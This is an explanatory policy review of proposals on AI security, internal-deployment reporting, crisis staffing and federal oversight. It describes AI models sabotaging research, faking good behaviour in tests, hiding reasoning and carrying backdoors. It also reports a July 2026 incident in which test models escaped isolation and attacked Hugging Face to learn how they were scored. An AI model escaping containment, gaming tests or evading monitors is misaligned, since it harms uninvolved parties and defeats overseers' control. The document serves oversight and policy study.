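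Internal models matter because they are usually more capable than anything the company has released, and few outsiders test them. They also often have access to sensitive systems, including the code and machines that train the next model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, but the comparable period has since shortened. Outside contractors had three weeks to test GPT-5, although Anderljung and colleagues had recommended six months. Employees may also use versions without the usual safety filters. The guide treats this as internal use even if the public has a filtered version of the same model.

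The guide covers two threats. A model might misbehave on its own, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. Or an insider, such as an employee working for a foreign government, might steal a model or use it to cause harm. For each threat, the company reports on means, motive and opportunity, a scheme taken from METR.

| | Autonomous misbehaviour | Insider threats |
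|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at software engineering and AI research; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored; cases of cheating on tasks | Background checks; security violations; how the company handles worrying behaviour |
| Opportunity | Systems it can change; how often monitors catch bad behaviour | Number of people with access to the weights or unfiltered versions; logging of their use |

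Serious harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so strong evidence against any one of them should be reassuring. Delaney and colleagues still want evidence on all three in case one argument fails. They expect arguments about means to weaken first, as models improve. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when the company regularly tests its controls by attacking them. They think motive will matter most in the long run, because a very capable and widely used model may have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, since models sometimes fake good behaviour in tests.

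The company puts this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that using the model internally is acceptably safe. The test is whether internal use adds meaningfully to the risk that publicly available systems already pose. This test is practical, but if a competitor releases a dangerous model, everyone else's internal models look safer by comparison.

A new report is due within 14 days if a riskier model or a serious incident undermines the existing safety case. Otherwise the company reports every three months, which should catch many small improvements that add up to a large one. Some of the experts interviewed for the 2024 paper had warned about this gradual change. If the 14-day limit had applied to Mythos Preview from its first internal use, regulators would have received a report by about 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement.

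### One report for California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have nearly the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from a model that evades its overseers. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

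The EU AI Act is less direct. It requires developers to manage the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models but does not specify whether internal use counts. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, clarifies much of this. It defines "use" to include use by the company itself. Signatories must assess whether a model could automate AI research, secure it against insiders and its own attempts to escape, and describe to the European AI Office how they use it to build or test other models.

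One report can serve all three because the requirements overlap and the American laws leave the contents largely open. The quarterly schedule comes from the state laws. The safety case gives the European AI Office the detailed justification that the Code requires, and the evidence on opportunity covers security and how the company uses the model. A company would write for the Code, which requires more detail, and send much the same material to the states. The guide goes beyond the legal minimum in places, particularly on insiders, and includes a disclaimer that it is not legal advice.

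Even with a common report, the rules differ in strictness. The Code binds only its signatories. The state laws set no minimum standard for a company's safety plan, so a company with weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately.

### Burden, leaks and secrecy

Companies may object that this reporting takes up their safety staff's time. Kraprayoon and colleagues replied that their requirement would cover only a few large companies with the resources to comply, and would not restrict what those companies build. The 2026 guide adds that companies can reuse recent test results and keep a routine report short if little has changed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a separate proposal, suggests that companies publish the confidential reports they already owe the states, with the sensitive parts removed.

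The burden on the government may be the bigger problem, because companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report everything. O'Brien and colleagues cite an American hotline for child sexual abuse material that has had trouble managing its reports. They propose a standard form with clear thresholds, which nobody had written as of 2024.

Companies worry that a leaked report could reveal trade secrets to competitors. The 2024 proposal therefore leaves a model's architecture, training data and training methods out of the reports, and would exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. These measures protect information about how a model was built fairly well. But reports would still include the location of the computers that trained the model and the company's incident response plans. A central office holding such details for every leading developer would be an obvious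 target for spies. The proposal calls for very strong security at that office and would limit which details it shares with other agencies.

Some companies may also have legal reasons to keep quiet, particularly about their most dangerous findings. Hersman points out that export control laws can make it an offence to pass on information that would help someone build a weapon, so a company can be safer staying silent than giving a warning. The 2024 paper found a similar problem with nuclear secrets and recommended that the clearinghouse work with Congress on legal protections.

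Secrecy also has a downside for the public. The 2023 paper's approach would have given users and civil society information they could use to press companies. Under the 2024 proposal, they might hear nothing while officials and companies work on a defence. The 2026 guide offers a compromise in which companies can publish a redacted summary about misbehaving models and give regulators the details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex. The guide compares this to security tests of computer networks, whose results companies rarely publish because an attacker could use them.

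Regulators who read the full report still depend on what the company chooses to put in it. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain anything they leave out. Giving outsiders access to the models is a better check. METR has since published a risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* SB 53 does not require companies to provide such access.

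## Research funding, crisis staffing and current work on frontier security

In 2025, O'Brien and co-authors studied which safety research a modest amount of funding could advance and how the government could find experts in an emergency. Much of his 2026 work responds to events such as an executive order in June and a break-in by OpenAI's models in July.

### Which research to fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which technical work on AI reliability and security is most worth funding. They listed 105 research areas and, between December 2024 and March 2025, received answers from 53 experts, about half of them academics.

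Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average scores gave each area a "promise" score out of 25.

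The table shows the top six areas. The last column gives the number of people who rated importance and tractability.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 and 3 |
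| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 and 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 and 9 |
| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 and 4 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 and 16 |

The exact order means little, because forecasting would have dropped to third if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Two entries in the published top 15 have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.5, although the authors' rule was that both averages must be at least 4.

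The authors asked people to rate only the areas they knew, which makes the scores better informed but also means that many respondents were probably judging their own fields. They had invited 515 researchers, many chosen for writing important papers on the listed areas. So it is not surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, though the authors call this a strong signal for funders.

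The broader pattern is more convincing. Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom. Several security problems scored high on importance but low on tractability. Access control scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and isolating the environments in which models run scored 4.57 and 3.43. The authors recommend larger programmes of two to five years for such problems, because $10 million would make little progress on them.

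### Bringing in experts during a crisis

Most people with these skills work outside government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) is about how governments can bring them in quickly during a crisis, an ability known as surge capacity. O'Brien and Williams wrote it with four co-authors from that institute and Cambridge ERA.

The authors describe seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years:

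- A public model works out classified facts about American spy satellites from unclassified sources.
- A military warning system raises alerts without the required checks by two human analysts.
- A hostile state activates a hidden backdoor in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure.
- An American intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes during a test and spreads.
- Hackers steal a model with strong biological design abilities and post it online.
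- Someone gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to have it put into a reservoir.

In a detailed version of the infrastructure case, power companies suspect that the AI defending the grid is ignoring certain attacks, but switching it off could disrupt the grid. Outside experts would look for a backdoor and design a safe way for people to take control without cutting the power.

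The government would need these experts within days or weeks, but even its faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. One route excludes employees of for-profit companies, another bars outsiders from doing work that regular staff already do, and a third offers no way to share salary costs with an employer. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only US citizens can get either clearance. Past drug use can also be a problem, and agencies judge it inconsistently.

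The paper's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A government office would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits and arrange their clearances in advance. The experts would keep their jobs and train together, perhaps twice a year. In a crisis, the office would send them to the agencies that needed them. They would serve as Special Government Employees, a status that allows up to 130 days of work a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. One option is to pay them on the normal federal scale and encourage their employers to make up the difference.

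This would deal with the clearance delay, which is probably the hardest to shorten once a crisis has begun, but it would not guarantee that the experts are available. A company may need its best security people most during a crisis, and the authors acknowledge that it may not want to lend them. The pay arrangement could also create a conflict of interest, because someone investigating a failed model might still be drawing part of their salary from its developer. The authors suggest keeping such people away from certain information and decisions, but in a small field that could rule out the person who knows the model best.

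They leave open whether the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the standards agency NIST should run the corps. Researchers at several leading AI companies told them they would be less likely to join a programme run by Homeland Security.

Some improvements could come sooner. Agencies could list the AI security experts they already have and, during a crisis, redirect contractors whose contracts allow it. They could also hire experts on "zero-hour" contracts, which pay only for hours worked but let the government complete their security clearances beforehand. The authors think agencies could take some of these steps within months and without new laws.

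### A national centre for testing and emergencies

A reserve still needs permanent staff to work with. The government's main civilian team for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In mid-2025 its annual budget was about $10 million, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's.

The Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of CAISI, called "CAISI+". The memo credits only an unnamed policy fellow, but FAS lists it under O'Brien's name. The centre would test models for dangerous abilities, fund research on controlling them and assess emergencies for the President. Its director could put warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

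Setting up the centre would cost $155–275 million, and running it would cost $67–155 million a year. It would need a fairly small amount of computing power, 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Security would be harder, because some tests require a full copy of a model and the centre would need a facility that could keep out a hostile state's hackers. Without one, holding these copies would create an unacceptable risk of theft, according to the memo.

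The proposal is weaker on legal powers. It builds on CAISI's voluntary agreements with companies and would have the White House study whether the centre needs more powers, such as the power to demand evidence after an incident. Until Congress granted such powers, the centre might have to warn the President about a model that its developer would not let it examine. It is also unclear whether CAISI suits the emergency role. The surge capacity report, which O'Brien co-wrote later that year, raises concerns about its limited resources and lack of experience in crisis response.

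### Giving defenders better tools

In May 2025, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, proposed differential access, which means shaping who can use AI with strong cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. O'Brien was one of the six authors. They set out three approaches, which a follow-up memo, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, matches to levels of risk:

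- Promote Access: developers make lower-risk capabilities widely available and encourage important defenders to adopt them.
- Manage Access: developers control who gets medium-risk capabilities and give certain defenders priority.
- Deny by Default: only selected defenders get the most dangerous capabilities, those on the level of a nation state's.

AI companies now do something similar. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, which is close to the report's Deny by Default approach. OpenAI offers a cyber defence model to a wider range of vetted users. In Lawfare, the report's team say they coined the term "differential access", though the companies may have arrived at the practice independently. They also criticise both companies for lacking a concrete plan for the organisations that need the most help.

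IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* says that Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved. It also argues that companies choose their partners without the government's classified knowledge of threats.

Any advantage is temporary, because attackers will eventually get similar models. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino put China's AI about seven to eight months behind America's. A large software company can fix a lot in that time, but a hospital with a few security staff may not be able to, even with the same model.

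### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

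O'Brien made three recommendations under his own name in his and Rosen's response in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. He wanted the NSA to consider models that a company never intends to release. A company might keep a model private because it is too easy to misuse or because it is useful for building the next one. The order leaves an important gap here because it ties the government's early access to the moment before a developer shares a model, and some models may never be shared.

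O'Brien also called for more research on securing AI agents. The order encourages agencies and infrastructure operators to use AI for defence, which puts agents close to the systems that most need protection. He argued that researchers still need to solve basic problems, including how to control agents and how groups of them interact. Respondents to the 2025 survey had rated both subjects highly.

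He welcomed the order's expansion of federal hiring of cybersecurity specialists but warned that hiring and clearances work "at the speed of bureaucracy, rather than at the speed of crises". His third recommendation was that the government hire a wider range of AI security experts and create the reserve corps, because the next crisis might involve biology or a loss of control over AI.

The order also sets up a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, which coordinates the search for software flaws, checks them and helps distribute patches. If a model found a flaw in hospital software, this clearinghouse would help get it fixed. The information clearinghouse that O'Brien and his co-authors proposed in 2024 would have focused more on the model's ability to find such flaws, and would have alerted agencies that could prepare for similar models.

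The order's classified test and early access scheme do part of the work of the office proposed in 2024, but they cover only hacking and impose no duty to report. The choice of the Treasury is surprising. The 2024 proposal would have put the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of responding to cyber threats, whereas the order has the Treasury consult CISA. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the Treasury is fairly new to AI and that little is public about which of its offices will lead.

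### The OpenAI/Hugging Face incident

Five weeks after the order, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models doing this to an uninvolved organisation entirely on their own.

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models escaped around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. The memo describes this as an attempt to find the answers to the test. METR, which published a brief independent investigation in August 2026, thought the main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on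 18 or 19 July and announced it on 21 July.

The incident fell outside the 2023 deployment corrections framework, because it began in an internal test and restricting customers would not have helped. Some of the earlier advice still applies, such as deciding beforehand who can shut a model down, but nobody can use that authority until someone notices the problem.

Covino and his co-authors want the government to apply the June order's voluntary scheme as soon as a company starts using a model internally. They also want standard rules for reporting internal risks and incidents. OpenAI's announcement came about 12 days after the escape, within the 14-day limit in the reporting guide O'Brien co-wrote. Faster reporting alone would have made little difference, because most of the delay was in detecting the escape.

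The memo's proposals on detection are therefore at least as important. They include a common format for security alerts about AI agents, lasting identifiers for agents that interact with critical infrastructure, and an exchange where model and cloud companies can cooperate to stop malicious agents. Identifiers would help only with agents that carry them, and an escaped model or an attacker's agent might not carry one.

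Hugging Face also reported that safeguards on leading commercial models hindered its defence. This supports the case for differential access, because safeguards that block requests related to hacking can also block requests from the victim of an attack. The memo calls for a federal strategy to give agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to strong cyber models. It also recommends requiring safety cases for high-stakes uses of AI, which goes further than O'Brien's June comments on a voluntary system.

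Covino and colleagues write that state laws in California, New York and Illinois would probably not have required OpenAI to report the incident because it likely fell below the laws' thresholds. They therefore suggest questions for Congress, including some about OpenAI, such as who detected the breach first, what data the models obtained and whether the company still uses the same models internally.

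Other questions are for the whole industry. The most useful is how many times in the past year a company's internal models exceeded their authorised limits, and how many of those cases the company disclosed. The answers would give Congress a first idea of how common the problem is, but a company with poor monitoring would detect fewer cases and could look safer than a more careful competitor.

### Arguments over federal oversight

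The Trump administration thinks more regulation would put America's lead in AI at risk. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by attributing that lead to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The order also rules out any new requirement for a licence or advance approval to develop or release a model, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

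Rules take up companies' time, and a slow approval process could delay useful products. These objections are weaker when one company's mistake harms another, as it did in July. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. Many of O'Brien's proposals, including a reserve corps and better testing staff, would also put most of the burden on the government rather than on developers.

There are also doubts about whether the government could do the job. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has gutted agencies, has contradictory impulses on regulation and is open to outside influence. This is a reason to rebuild agencies before giving them difficult new duties. Some respondents to the 2025 survey worried instead that monitoring AI agents overlaps with surveillance, so they wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct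 government control.

Self-regulation is another option. In October 2026 the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force alongside six leading AI developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that under the plan the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Such a body would have technical expertise, but its members would write their own rules. At its first meeting, the force assigned the official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. If the reporting covers internal models, it could meet one of the July memo's main demands.

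IAPS lists two newer memos under O'Brien's name. Its list is unreliable on authorship, since it also includes *After Mythos*, whose page names only Rosen and Covino as authors. That memo does share several of O'Brien's ideas, including the reserve corps and government testing of internal models.

In *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy*, the institute calls for policies that cover the most powerful systems throughout their lifecycle. *Scaling Securely*, the most recent memo on the list, is about sudden jumps in ability that could outpace safeguards. It gives the executive branch a six-month agenda for strengthening oversight and government capacity while keeping America's technological lead.
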